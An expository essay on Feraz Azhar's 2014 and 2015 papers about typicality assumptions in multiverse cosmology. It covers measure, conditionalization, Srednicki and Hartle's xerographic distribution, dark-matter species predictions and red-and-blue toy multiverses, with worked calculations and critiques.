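# Feraz Azhar on typicality assumptions and prediction in multiverse cosmology

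## Why a multiverse theory needs an assumption about who we are

In cosmology, a multiverse is a universe made of many regions, or domains, in which the constants of nature and perhaps the effective laws of physics differ. The idea comes mainly from two theories, inflation and string theory. Inflation holds that the early universe went through a burst of accelerating expansion. In most versions of the theory, this expansion never stops everywhere at once, so new regions like ours keep forming. String theory allows an enormous number of different states of empty space, each with its own particles and constants. There are perhaps $10^{500}$ of these states, by an estimate that the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin cites in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011). Together, the two theories imply that regions of every type should form somewhere, but we can observe only our own.

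Feraz Azhar, a philosopher of physics at Notre Dame, asks how physicists could test a multiverse theory. In *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2014), he argues that predictions can depend on whether we take ourselves to be typical of the observers in the multiverse, so physicists can't ignore that question or assume an answer to it. In *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015), he compares typicality with rival assumptions and finds that it makes our observations more probable when the theory is held fixed, but not always when the theory can vary too.

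A multiverse theory gives a probability distribution over the constants, such as the probability that a domain has a given density of dark energy. This distribution describes domains, most of which may contain no observers. Vilenkin gives the mass of the neutron as an example. If neutrons were one percent lighter, protons would decay into them, nuclei would lose their charge, and there would be no atoms, while neutrons one percent heavier would decay even inside nuclei, leaving hydrogen as the only element. If most domains are like this, even a true theory will assign a tiny probability to the values we measure, and rejecting it for that reason would be a mistake.

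### Measure, conditionalization and typicality

A physicist has to make three choices to get from the distribution to a prediction. In *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology*, Azhar and Butterfield (2016) present these as three problems, following earlier work by the cosmologists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark.

The measure problem is the problem of how to count domains or events when assigning probabilities. Counting domains, the seemingly natural unit, gives probabilities that depend on how we divide them. If the domains with our values of the constants are much smaller than the others, cutting the large ones into pieces the size of ours changes the probabilities radically, though nothing physical has changed. The problem is much worse for infinite sets, where proportions depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, but if they are listed as 1, 3, 2,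 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers for each even one, the even share approaches a third. The infinitely many events in an eternally inflating universe pose the same problem, so cosmologists count up to a cutoff time and then let the cutoff go to infinity. Most events always lie close to the cutoff because the inflating volume grows exponentially, and Vilenkin concedes that the answer depends on which time variable one uses, although he adds that the predictions for dark energy are not very sensitive to it.

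Some critics think that the problem won't be solved. The philosopher John Norton (2018), in *Eternal inflation*, holds that we can't recover a unique probability measure over the domains, and that only a weaker, non-probabilistic kind of inductive reasoning applies to them. If he is right, the later steps have no probabilities to work with. Azhar's two papers assume well-defined probabilities without trying to settle this question, and the 2015 paper also assumes that the number of relevant observers is finite.

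Conditionalization means throwing out the domains that fail some condition and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they again add up to one. The usual warrant is the weak anthropic principle, which the physicist Brandon Carter stated in 1974: our expectations about what we will see have to be "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". How much to throw out is a matter of degree:

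- The bottom-up approach throws out nothing.
- The anthropic approach keeps the domains that meet some conditions thought necessary for our existence, such as having galaxies.
- The top-down approach keeps only the domains that match everything we have measured, except the quantity to be predicted.

Both stricter schemes are hard to carry out. For the anthropic one, somebody has to decide which physical conditions represent "us". For the top-down one, Azhar and Butterfield point to a balance that nobody knows how to strike in practice. The quantity to be predicted must be related to the data already fixed, or fixing them doesn't help predict it, but it must not follow from them completely, or the prediction only repeats what we put in.

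Even after both of these choices are made, typicality is still open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) imagines a theory that posits 100 universes, of which 90 are lifeless, nine contain a million observers each, and one contains a billion. Conditionalizing on the presence of observers leaves ten universes. A universe picked at random from these ten has a 90% probability of being thinly populated, but an *observer* picked at random has a probability of $1000/1009$, or just over 99%, of living in the crowded one. Nothing in the theory determines whether we should reason as if our universe were picked at random or as if we were. Bostrom thinks we should treat ourselves as randomly picked observers, and most physicists who do this kind of calculation would agree, but this is an additional assumption.

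A similar problem arises when the quantity is continuous. A theory and a conditionalization scheme together give a probability distribution, and we have to decide how far into its tail our measured value can lie before it counts against the theory.

### Mediocrity and the self-sampling assumption

Vilenkin's answer is the principle of mediocrity: we should reason as if we were typical. He introduced it in 1995, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology*, as the advice to think of ourselves as a civilization picked at random from all those in the multiverse. For a set of constants $\alpha$ this gives

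$$d\mathcal{P}(\alpha) \propto w(\alpha)\,\mathcal{N}(\alpha)\,d\alpha,$$

where $w(\alpha)$ is the probability density for an inflating universe with those constants to form, and $\mathcal{N}(\alpha)$ is the average number of civilizations that such a universe ever contains. Lifeless universes drop out because $\mathcal{N}$ is zero there. That much is ordinary anthropic reasoning. What the principle adds is that a universe with twice as many civilizations gets twice the weight, and in *Quantum Cosmology and the Constants of Nature* Vilenkin explains that he chose a new name to mark this difference. A prediction is then a range. At 95% confidence one discards 2.5% of the distribution at each end and expects to find our value in between.

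The principle's record is mixed. Its main success is a prediction about dark energy. Most galaxies, and so presumably most observers, should be in regions where the dark energy density is close to the density of matter at the time galaxies formed, and in the late 1990s astronomers found roughly that much dark energy. But the 1995 paper also predicted that defects left over from phase transitions, such as cosmic strings, had seeded the galaxies, and later observations favoured fluctuations from inflation instead. It is hard to tell why this prediction failed, because the calculation relied not only on mediocrity but also on a particular cutoff and on guesses about how inflation works.

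Bostrom arrived at a very similar rule from a more general worry. In a big enough universe, random processes will produce observers in every possible brain state, so someone will make every possible observation. In *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, Bostrom (2002) compares a theory on which the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin with one on which it has 3.1. Both make it practically certain that someone will record 2.7. If our evidence is only that such a reading occurs, it cannot favour either theory, and the same goes for every other experiment. Bostrom's solution is to treat the fact that *we* got the reading as our evidence and adopt the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which says that an observer should reason as though she were a random draw from all the observers in her reference class. Nearly everyone who measures the temperature gets 2.7 if the first theory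 is true, and hardly anyone does if the second is, so our reading strongly supports the first.

The choice of reference class, the set of observers among whom we count ourselves, can change the probabilities we assign. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, retell a toy example from Jaume Garriga and Vilenkin. A universe has equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of their own civilization. An astronomer who counts herself among the astronomers should think she is equally likely to live in a large or a small one. An ordinary citizen should think a large one more likely, since most citizens live in large civilizations.

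Sean Carroll, in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), treats mediocrity and the SSA as names for the same assumption, along with "typicality", "indifference" and "the Copernican principle". For many purposes that is fair, since under both we reason as if we were random members of a class. But they have different origins and usually count different observers. Vilenkin wanted to predict constants of nature and sampled civilizations. Bostrom's rule covers any hypothesis that bears on how many observers there are and what they see. It leaves the reference class open, although in the 2002 paper he provisionally includes every observer who will ever have existed. The version of mediocrity that Azhar tests in 2015 is in effect the SSA applied to a much narrower class, the observers who measure exactly our data.

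### Exact copies and the xerographic distribution

Not everyone accepts that we may assume typicality. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued that it is a "selection fallacy" to calculate as though some process had picked us at random from a class of observers, because we have no evidence that any such process took place. Their follow-up, *Science in a Very Large Universe*, published in a journal in 2010, is more constructive, and Azhar built his 2015 paper on it.

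They begin with $D_0$, which is all the information humanity has, including information about itself. $D_0$ occurs once in a small universe but probably recurs in a very large one. A region the size of our observable universe can be in only finitely many distinguishable quantum states (Vilenkin gives an estimate of about $\exp(10^{122})$), so an unlimited number of such regions with randomly set initial conditions will contain exact duplicates of ours. These duplicates share everything in $D_0$ but may differ in what happens next.

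Srednicki and Hartle then separate two kinds of probability. A likelihood is the probability of some data given a hypothesis. The *third-person* likelihood $P(D_0|T)$ is the probability, given a theory $T$, that our data occur at least once, somewhere. An onlooker outside the universe could check it, but it is nearly useless for comparing theories of very large universes, which was also Bostrom's worry. If ten million places each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing our data, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}$, about 0.99995. A rival theory that raises the chance at each place to one in a thousand makes our data a thousand times more common, but its likelihood is only slightly closer to 1.

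The *first-person* likelihood $P^{(1p)}(D_0|T,\xi)$ is the probability that *we* observe the data. Computing it requires what Srednicki and Hartle call the xerographic distribution, $\xi$, after photocopying. If there are $N$ copies of us at locations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, $\xi$ assigns each location $x_A$ a probability $\xi_A$ that we are the copy there, and these probabilities add up to 1. Typicality is the uniform case, $\xi_A = 1/N$. Any other choice treats us as atypical in some way. $\xi$ can also cover a wider class than the exact copies, such as all observers, whatever they see.

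*The Xerographic Distribution* (Srednicki and Hartle 2010), a short talk paper, gives the clearest explanation of why the theory can't supply $\xi$ itself. Its example is a universe that is finite, classical and fully deterministic. Suppose we know its laws and its initial state exactly. We can then work out where every copy of $D_0$ is and what each copy will see next, and the theory leaves out no physical fact. If the copies have different futures, we still can't say what we will see, because nothing in the laws or the initial state marks one of the copies as "us". Quantum mechanics doesn't help, because the probabilities it adds for what happens at each location are also third-person. Solving the measure problem would give us a way to count the copies, which makes a uniform $\xi$ well defined, but it wouldn't show that we should use a uniform $\xi$.

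I find no one in this dispute who denies that gap.

 

Azhar and colleagues repeat in 2026 that a theory's probabilities for the state of the universe contain nothing about who the observer is, although Azhar by then assumes typicality. The disagreement is over how to supply this missing information. Srednicki and Hartle treat $\xi$ as a hypothesis like any other, so observations test the pair $(T,\xi)$, which they call a *framework*. When a framework fails, either part may be wrong. A physicist who insists on a uniform $\xi$ must always blame the theory, and Srednicki and Hartle see no justification for that rule. Azhar sometimes lists the parts of a framework more fully, as a theory, a measure, a conditionalization scheme and a xerographic distribution.

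### Three planets

A small example shows how this works. Suppose a theory $T$ implies that exactly three planets hold observers with our data, and that the next measurement will read A on the first two planets and B on the third. Srednicki and Hartle compute the first-person probability of a future result $q$ by taking its probability at each location and weighting it by $\xi$:

$$P^{(1p)}(q|T,\xi,D_0)=\sum_A \xi_A\,P(q \text{ at } x_A|T,D_0 \text{ at } x_A).$$

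With a uniform $\xi$, the probability of reading A is $\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot 0=\tfrac23$. If $\xi$ is instead concentrated entirely on the third planet, the probability of A is zero and the framework predicts B with certainty. Both cases use the same theory, with the same events on each planet.

If the measurement gives A, the third-planet framework is ruled out. If it gives B, the third-planet framework assigned that result probability 1, while the uniform framework assigned it $\tfrac13$. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two should then be 75% confident in the third-planet framework. In this sense, data can be evidence about $\xi$ as well as about $T$.

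However, a physicist would need a reason to start with so much confidence in the third planet. If nothing we know sets it apart, she has as much reason to favour the first or second, and if she divides her confidence evenly among the three one-planet distributions, she again assigns A a probability of $\tfrac23$. A lopsided $\xi$ makes a distinctive prediction only when there is some reason to favour particular copies. Srednicki and Hartle accept something close to this for repeated laboratory experiments, where they see no evident variable on which to base an assumption of atypicality.

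Their own case for a non-uniform $\xi$ involves Boltzmann brains, observers that form by random fluctuation with false memories that may match ours. Suppose a theory predicts one ordinary observer with our data and a vast number of Boltzmann brains with the same data. If $\xi$ is uniform, we are almost certainly one of the brains and should expect the next few seconds to be chaotic. They aren't, so that framework fails. If $\xi$ is instead concentrated entirely on the ordinary observer, the same theory predicts an orderly future, which is what we observe. The copies in this case differ physically, in whether their records are accurate, but whether that difference justifies saving the theory in this way is a further question.

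In the planet example, $\xi$ affects only predictions for the next measurement. Our data occur on all three planets, so the framework accounts for them equally well however we divide $\xi$ among the planets. $\xi$ can affect the likelihood of existing data only if it also covers observers who see something else, as in the 2015 paper's model of red and blue domains. Instead of $\xi$, the 2014 paper uses a rougher notion, on which we are typical if the values we observe lie at or near the peak of the conditionalized distribution. Azhar and Butterfield warn that the two notions differ for atypical observers, because a non-uniform $\xi$ lets one choose exactly which domains get extra weight, which distance from a peak does not.

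## The 2014 paper: how typicality changes a prediction about dark matter

Weinstein (2005), in *Anthropic reasoning and typicality in multiverse cosmology and string theory*, pointed out that the phrase "our presence as observers" in Carter's weak anthropic principle is ambiguous, because it could refer to observers in general or to us. On the general reading, a physicist discards the lifeless universes and has to assume that we are typical of the observers who remain. Weinstein thinks nothing supports this assumption. He imagines a "Googolverse" with $10^{100}$ sorts of universe, of which $10^5$ support observers. Nearly all of these observers are Aliens, and only 17 sorts of universe support Humans. The values we measure are unusual among the $10^5$ but ordinary among the 17, so whether the theory has failed depends on whether we count ourselves as observers or as Humans.

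Weinstein prefers the narrower reading. He would condition on as detailed a description of ourselves as possible, and once this includes precise values for all cosmological parameters, he writes, "there is no need at all for a principle of mediocrity". Theories then become very hard to reject, since any theory that gives our universe a non-zero probability is allowed. Weinstein accepts this, and asks why anyone would expect to reason inductively from a single data point. Aguirre and Tegmark, in *Multiple universes, cosmic coincidences, and other dark matters*, see this difficulty as the main danger of top-down conditionalization, because a theory on which our observations are incredibly rare would not be ruled out.

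Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, also want to use everything we know, but they keep typicality. Their ideal reference class contains all observers with exactly the same information, including details such as an observer's address and her dog's name. When these observers all make the same measurement, the class splits into subclasses by result, and the probability of a result is the fraction of observers who get it. They argue that each observer may treat herself as a random member of the class because nothing she knows distinguishes her from the others.

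Azhar replies to both that nobody knows how to turn "us" into a list of physical conditions. We can require a domain to have our values of the constants, but we can't deduce which creatures such a domain will contain. If it contains creatures unlike us, we again have to ask how typical we are. Garriga and Vilenkin concede that real calculations have to specify observers by "a small subset of all available information". To predict the sum of the neutrino masses, for example, they would use all human-like observers who measured our values for the other constants. This specification leaves out the abundance of galaxy clusters, which they know is correlated with the neutrino masses.

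Azhar's reply does more damage to Weinstein, who needs the list to be complete. Garriga and Vilenkin have a fallback for a class that is too wide, which is to assume typicality until the missing information turns up. If everyone in the class bets this way, they say, there will be more winners than losers. Azhar shows that we might be atypical of a badly specified class, but not that some other bet would do better. (In 2026 Azhar and colleagues adopt a reference class very close to the ideal one, and set aside the question of how to use it in practice.)

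### The most probable mixture

Azhar's other argument is a calculation about dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity. Nobody knows what dark matter consists of. Physicists have proposed many candidate particles, such as axions and sterile neutrinos, and several kinds could exist together. Aguirre and Tegmark suppose that the density of each species varies independently from one domain to the next. They express the density $\rho_i$ of species $i$ as a ratio to the density of ordinary matter. The observed total, $\rho_o$, is about 5. They ask whether we should expect one species or several to make up most of this total.

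Species that probably have tiny densities drop out, since a tiny density is compatible with any total. For the rest, Aguirre and Tegmark assume that near $\rho_o$ the probability rises with density as a power law, $\rho_i^{\beta_i}$. This is a probability per unit of $\ln\rho_i$, so the interval from 1 to 2 counts as just as wide as the interval from 2 to 4. They conditionalize top-down, by requiring the densities to add up to $\rho_o$, and look for the most probable combination. The product of the power laws is largest when shifting a little density from one species to another no longer increases it. This happens when $\beta_i/\rho_i$ is the same for every species, which gives

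$$\rho_i=\frac{\beta_i}{\beta}\,\rho_o,\qquad \beta=\sum_j\beta_j.$$

Equal exponents therefore give equal shares, and exponents of 1 and 2 give a split of one third to two thirds. One species dominates only if its exponent is far larger than the others', which Aguirre and Tegmark can't rule out. Otherwise we should expect several species in similar amounts.

Here the peak of the distribution determines the prediction. Azhar keeps the same theory and the same observed total, and moves away from the peak. For two species with a common exponent $\beta^\star>1$, he sets $\rho_1=\epsilon\rho_o/2$, so that $\epsilon=1$ is the equal split and $\epsilon=2$ means that the first species supplies everything. The probability relative to the peak is then

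$$\frac{\mathcal{P}}{\mathcal{P}^{\text{MAX}}}=\left[\epsilon(2-\epsilon)\right]^{\beta^\star}.$$

For $N$ species, he sets $\rho_1=\epsilon\rho_o/N$ and divides the remainder equally among the others, and the bracket becomes $\epsilon\left(\frac{N-\epsilon}{N-1}\right)^{N-1}$.

Azhar works out the case where the bracket equals 0.010. With two species, $\epsilon$ is 1.995, so one of them supplies 1.995/2, or 99.75%, of the dark matter. With ten species, $\epsilon$ is 5.539, so one supplies about 55% and the other nine about 5% each. A physicist who insists on the peak therefore predicts several comparable species, while one who allows values far enough from it can predict a single dominant species. Experiments could in principle distinguish these predictions.

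### How improbable is an uneven split?

Azhar's relative probabilities compare the height of a density curve at two points. Such heights depend on the variable, and they aren't the probability of any range of outcomes. Take two species with $\beta^\star=2$. Per unit of $\rho$ rather than $\ln\rho$, each species' distribution rises as $\rho^{\beta^\star-1}$, or simply as $\rho$. Conditioning on the total then gives the first species' share $x$ the density $6x(1-x)$, and integrating this gives actual probabilities:

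| Larger species' share | Height relative to peak, using $\ln\rho$ | Height relative to peak, using $\rho$ | Probability of a split at least this uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 5.6% |
| 99.75% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.004% |

The two middle columns describe the same distribution, yet at a 90% share they differ by almost a factor of three. Only the last column is the same whichever variable one uses. When $\beta^\star=1$, the equal split is still the most probable one if one uses $\ln\rho$, but the distribution of shares is flat if one uses $\rho$. Azhar excludes this case by assuming $\beta^\star>1$, but Aguirre and Tegmark mention an argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg, originally about the cosmological constant, that would make the exponent 1. Weinstein had already remarked that a flat distribution has no typical values,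 just as a fair die has no typical roll.

Suppose instead that "typical" means that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who match our data. Suppose also that the number of observers per unit of ordinary matter depends only on the total amount of dark matter. With $\beta^\star=2$, a physicist who assumes typicality in this sense predicts, at 95% confidence, that the first species supplies between 9% and 91% of the total, rather than an equal split. A 90% share for one species would mildly surprise her, but she could accept it without concluding that we are atypical.

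I think Azhar's calculation is weaker than it looks. It shows that one distribution contains both likely and unlikely outcomes, and that they differ in a way we could measure. To get a different distribution from the same theory, he would need a non-uniform xerographic distribution, which he recommends allowing for in the 2014 paper but doesn't use there.

Some authors deny that typicality is an assumption. *Typicality Defended* (2007) treats an atypical observation as simply one with an anomalously low likelihood, once the likelihoods of all possible observations add up to one. In *Testing the Multiverse*, Barnes (2017) calls closeness to the peak a rule of thumb, which works when rival theories have similar prior probabilities and similarly wide distributions. He argues that we should compare how probable each theory makes the value we observe. Suppose experiments found a 90:10 split. The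 theory with $\beta^\star=2$ gives this split a density of 0.54, and a rival with $\beta^\star=1$ gives it a density of 1. The result favours the rival by less than two to one, even though the split lies far from the first theory's peak. Azhar notes that he is assessing the predictions of one specified theory rather than comparing several, but without an alternative it is hard to say how far from the peak is too far.

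### Does fixing one quantity answer Weinstein?

Weinstein wanted to condition on everything we know, but the example fixes only the total density of dark matter. Azhar himself raises the objection that this one number comes nowhere near specifying "our presence", so it is no surprise that typicality still matters. He doubts that further constraints would help, though he doesn't rule it out. He argues that if a theory implies many copies of everything we know, we still have to ask whether we are typical of them.

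The model supports him better than the objection suggests. Aguirre and Tegmark fix the total density because it is essentially all anyone knows about dark matter, and they also require the other parameters to agree with observation. Since they treat the species' densities as independent of those parameters, fixing the parameters doesn't change the probabilities of the different splits. In this model, conditioning on everything we know therefore leaves the split undetermined. But they assume independence for simplicity. In a realistic theory, the other constants might be correlated with the split or even determine it, and then Weinstein's method would give a sharp prediction without assuming typicality.

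When the split does stay open, Weinstein's rule that we should expect whatever has a non-zero probability can't predict it, because every split has a non-zero probability. He does allow ordinary significance tests, arguing that they treat the observations as random rather than the observer. That works for noise in a detector, but in a multiverse where every split occurs somewhere, the outcome is random for us only because we don't know which domain we are in. Treating our split as a random draw from the matching domains therefore already assumes typicality.

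### Correlated species and overlapping predictions

Azhar (2016), in *Spectra of conditionalization and typicality in the multiverse*, repeats the exercise with species that need not be independent. Each of the $N$ species now has a Gaussian distribution with the same peak, near the observed density, and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Every pair has the same correlation $r$. Equal shares are still the most probable top-down result, whatever the value of $r$. If one species has $\epsilon$ times its equal share, the probability relative to the peak is

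$$\exp\left\{-\frac{\rho_o^2}{2\sigma^2(1-r)}\,\frac{(\epsilon-1)^2}{N(N-1)}\right\}.$$

For two species with $\sigma=\rho_o/5$, a 3:1 split has a relative probability of 0.21 if they are uncorrelated and 0.04 if $r=1/2$. Positively correlated densities tend to rise and fall together, so uneven splits are rarer. The same formula gives a split at least this uneven a probability of about 8% without the correlation and about 1% with it. At 95% confidence, observing a 3:1 split would count against the correlated theory but not the uncorrelated one.

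The shape of the distribution can reverse the prediction. When Azhar adds a strong non-Gaussian term to the two-species case, the most probable splits become roughly 3.5 to 1.5, and the equal split becomes a local minimum of probability. Assuming typicality then leads to a prediction of one dominant species, while assuming atypicality can lead to a prediction of two equal ones.

He also considers bottom-up conditionalization, which doesn't fix the total. He divides the possible densities into $M$ bins and assumes that the peak of the distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere on the resulting grid. The expected number of species in the highest occupied bin is

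$$\langle j\rangle=\frac{N}{M^N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}k^{N-1},$$

which is about 1.015 for three species and 100 bins. So if we assume typicality, bottom-up reasoning predicts one dominant species where the Gaussian top-down case predicts several. In both cases, moving away from the peak can reverse the prediction.

This comparison doesn't quite apply the two schemes to the same theory, though. The bottom-up average reflects ignorance of where a theory's peak lies, whereas the top-down Gaussian theory puts every species' peak at the same density. Bottom-up reasoning applied to that Gaussian theory would also predict equal densities, though with too large a total. Aguirre and Tegmark's power laws give a cleaner contrast. Two species whose probabilities peak at very different densities, both far above $\rho_o$, can still have similar exponents near $\rho_o$. One species would then dominate in a typical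 domain, but the two would have similar shares in domains whose total density matches ours.

For anthropic conditionalization, Azhar multiplies the theory's distribution by a factor that falls as the total density of dark matter rises, and asks how many equal species would make the observed total the most probable. In one example, assuming typicality gives two or five species, and assuming atypicality gives seven. But the "atypical" case assumes only that the observed total is 14% above the most probable value, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation with Azhar's parameters. A difference that small would not ordinarily be called atypical. The observed total is only weak evidence for any of these numbers of species over the others.

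Azhar concludes that different frameworks can make the same prediction. If experimenters found one dominant species of dark matter, this would fit bottom-up conditionalization with typicality, top-down conditionalization of a Gaussian theory with atypicality, or top-down conditionalization of the non-Gaussian theory with typicality. Finding two species that contribute equally would be just as ambiguous. Azhar (2016), in *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology*, calls this a "significant and problematic under-determination of multiverse frameworks by data". He adds that the under-determination would have to persist in more realistic models and for other observables, and that prior probabilities for the frameworks could help separate them.

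Part of the overlap comes from describing predictions so coarsely. If "atypical" can mean any distance from the peak, a framework can accommodate almost any outcome its theory allows, but it doesn't make them all equally probable. The two-species theory with $\beta^\star=2$ gives a 5.6% probability that one species supplies more than 90% of the dark matter. If another framework made this 50% probable, finding such a split would favour that framework by a factor of about nine.

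## The 2015 paper: testing typicality against rival assumptions

In the 2015 paper, Azhar compares frameworks by how probable they make our data. His toy multiverse, which extends one by Srednicki and Hartle, is simple enough that he can calculate every probability exactly.

### Red and blue domains

The toy multiverse has $N$ domains, each either red or blue. The colours stand for two values of an observable quantity, such as the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. A theory specifies the colour of every domain but not where the observers are. Each domain contains observers with probability $p$, independently of its colour and of the other domains. (Azhar also lets $p$ vary between domains, which doesn't change his general results.) The model ignores how many observers a domain contains, so an occupied domain counts as one place where we might be. We observe that our own domain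 is red.

Azhar considers two main choices for the xerographic distribution $\xi$, the assumed probabilities for which observers we are. The first, which he calls the principle of mediocrity, is that we are equally likely to be in any occupied red domain. The second is that we are equally likely to be in any occupied domain of either colour. He classes the second as non-mediocrity, although it is also a kind of typicality. He also allows versions of both that ignore some domains, and classes those as non-mediocrity too.

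To get the first-person likelihood of seeing red, one goes through every possible arrangement of observers, multiplies its probability by the share of $\xi$ that falls on observers who see red, and adds up the results. If $N_R$ domains are red and $p$ is the same everywhere, this gives

$$P^{(1p)}(\text{red}\,|\,T,\text{mediocrity})=1-(1-p)^{N_R},$$

$$P^{(1p)}(\text{red}\,|\,T,\text{all observers})=\frac{N_R}{N}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right].$$

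Under mediocrity, all of $\xi$'s weight is on observers who see red, as long as there are any. The likelihood is therefore the third-person likelihood, the probability that somebody sees red. Under typicality among all observers, the bracketed term is the probability that anyone exists, and $N_R/N$ is the probability that a randomly chosen occupied domain is red.

Suppose that one theory makes 10 of 100 domains red, another makes all 100 red, and $p=0.5$. Under mediocrity, our data have a likelihood of 0.999 on the first theory and practically 1 on the second, so seeing red barely distinguishes the two, even though 90% of domains are blue on the first. Under typicality among all observers, the likelihoods are 0.10 and practically 1, so seeing red favours the second theory by ten to one.

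In 2026, Azhar and colleagues used a textbook problem to show what is wrong with this kind of insensitivity. One urn holds two white balls and eight black ones, and another holds eight white and two black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. The probability that she picked the mostly black urn falls from 1/2 to 1/5. If she used only the fact that her urn contains at least one white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, since that is true of both urns. They were criticising Hartle and Srednicki's 2007 proposal to judge theories only by whether our data occur somewhere, but the criticism also applies to mediocrity as Azhar defined it in 2015, because the likelihoods are the same.

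### The three results

Azhar finds that the best framework combines "all red" with mediocrity, though typicality among all observers does equally well here because everyone sees red. He also finds that for any fixed theory, none of the alternatives he considers does better than mediocrity. But when the theory and $\xi$ can both vary, a framework with mediocrity can do worse than one without it.

The first two results have the same explanation. Typicality among all observers multiplies the probability of each arrangement by the fraction of occupied domains that are red, which is at most 1, while mediocrity multiplies it by exactly 1 whenever anyone sees red. Ignoring some domains can only remove arrangements from the sum, and turning blue domains red can only add them.

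Mediocrity gains little support from its success with a fixed theory. Srednicki and Hartle had already found that it "trivially" beats typicality among all observers in their version of the model. If we assume that we are among the observers who see red, the assumption is almost guaranteed to fit the fact that we see red. The result also doesn't favour a uniform distribution, because, as Azhar notes, any $\xi$ over the observers who see our data gives the same likelihood, however uneven it is. His test compares reference classes and can't detect whether we are typical within the one that does best.

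Azhar chose this class because it is the most specific one the model allows, a limiting case of top-down conditionalization. He also accepts that the description of the class should leave out the quantity one wants to predict. In this model, leaving out colour gives the class of all observers. So a physicist who wants to test theories using colour, and who applies mediocrity as Garriga and Vilenkin recommend, would use the distribution that Azhar classifies as non-mediocrity.

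The philosopher Simon Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, denies that we can test $\xi$ at all. He argues that there is no true $\xi$ for observations to reveal, as tosses can reveal a coin's bias, beyond the trivial fact that each observer is who she is. He uses Bostrom's example of a dungeon with 90 prisoners in blue cells and 10 in red ones. A prisoner who starts with a uniform $\xi$ and learns that her cell is blue should drop the red cells, which leaves a probability of 1/90 for each blue cell. If she instead treats the uniform $\xi$ over all 100 cells as a hypothesis that has passed a test, she still gives credence to a distribution on which her cell might be red, though she knows it isn't.

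That last charge isn't decisive, because the prisoner could adjust her confidence in $\xi$ as a starting point and then drop the red cells anyway. But Friederich's way of updating raises a problem for Azhar's comparison. If we start with typicality among all observers, learn that we see red, and drop the observers who see blue, we end up with mediocrity. So the two assumptions that Azhar treats as competing may be a single assumption, before and after we account for what we see.

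### When mediocrity loses

Azhar uses examples with three and four domains to show that mediocrity can perform worse than rival assumptions. The table gives likelihoods for the three-domain case. The first three frameworks are his, and the last pairs mediocrity with a better theory.

| Theory | Assumption about who we are | Likelihood of red | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
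| One red | Mediocrity | $p$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Red, red, blue | Typical among all observers in the first two domains | $p(2-p)$ | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Two red | Typical among all observers | $\tfrac23p(p^2-3p+3)$ | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Red, red, blue | Mediocrity | $p(2-p)$ | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

"One red" with mediocrity scores lower than "red, red, blue" with the restricted distribution at every value of $p$ between 0 and 1, but it scores lower than "two red" with typicality among all observers only when $p$ is below about 0.63. The pattern is similar with four domains. At $p=0.5$, "two red" with mediocrity scores 0.75, while "red, red, red, blue" with typicality among observers in the first three domains scores 0.875.

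Azhar leaves out the last row because he is looking for winning frameworks that don't use mediocrity. But that row shows that the gain comes entirely from the theory. Two red domains give twice as many places where somebody might see red, and this helps mediocrity as much as it helps the restricted distribution. Azhar's result for fixed theories implies that whenever a framework beats one that uses mediocrity, we can replace the winner's $\xi$ with mediocrity and do at least as well, so mediocrity can lose only if something forbids pairing it with the better theory.

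### The probability that we don't exist

Azhar and colleagues object to the 2010 formulas themselves. Under typicality among all observers, the probabilities of seeing red and seeing blue don't add up to 1. They fall short by $(1-p)^N$, the probability that there are no observers anywhere. The formulas thus give a first-person probability to our finding that we don't exist, which is an impossible observation. Without that term, and with the same expected number of observers in every domain, the probability of seeing red is $N_R/N$, which doesn't depend on $p$. Theories then rank by their fraction of red, which is 1/3 for "one red", 2/3 for "two red" and 1 for "all red".

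The correction makes no difference when we compare two theories using typicality among all observers, because the bracket is the same for both and cancels. But it removes Azhar's third result. Given that we exist, mediocrity makes seeing red certain on any theory with at least one red domain, so no framework can give it a higher probability. The differences between $p$ and $p(2-p)$ in the table reflect only how likely it is that someone who sees red exists.

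Azhar could reply that he defined the data as the existence of observers who see red, so making their existence more probable should count in a theory's favor. But that is a third-person likelihood, which hardly distinguishes between theories of a very large universe.

The methods also treat the number of observers differently. If half the domains are red, with a million observers in each red domain and one in each blue domain, the 2010 formula makes red and blue equally probable, while the 2026 method makes red almost certain. A later model in *The Observer Strikes Back* (2015), by Hartle and the physicist Thomas Hertog, has no term for our not existing, but it also doesn't account for how many observers each possible universe contains. Suppose a theory gives equal chances to a universe of 1,000 red domains and a universe of 10 blue ones, with $p=0.5$. Both universes almost certainly contain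 at least one observer, so Hartle and Hertog's rule gives red a probability of about 50%, while the 2026 rule gives it 99% because the red universe has a hundred times as many observers on average.

### Boltzmann brains and the choice of framework

Azhar concludes that we should find the framework with the highest posterior probability and *infer* from it how typical we are. He assumes that all the frameworks under consideration have equal priors, so the one with the highest likelihood also has the highest posterior probability. If every theory could be paired with mediocrity, this procedure would always pick mediocrity or an assumption that ties with it, and we would learn nothing about our typicality. The conclusion therefore depends on which combinations of theory and typicality assumption we decide to allow beforehand.

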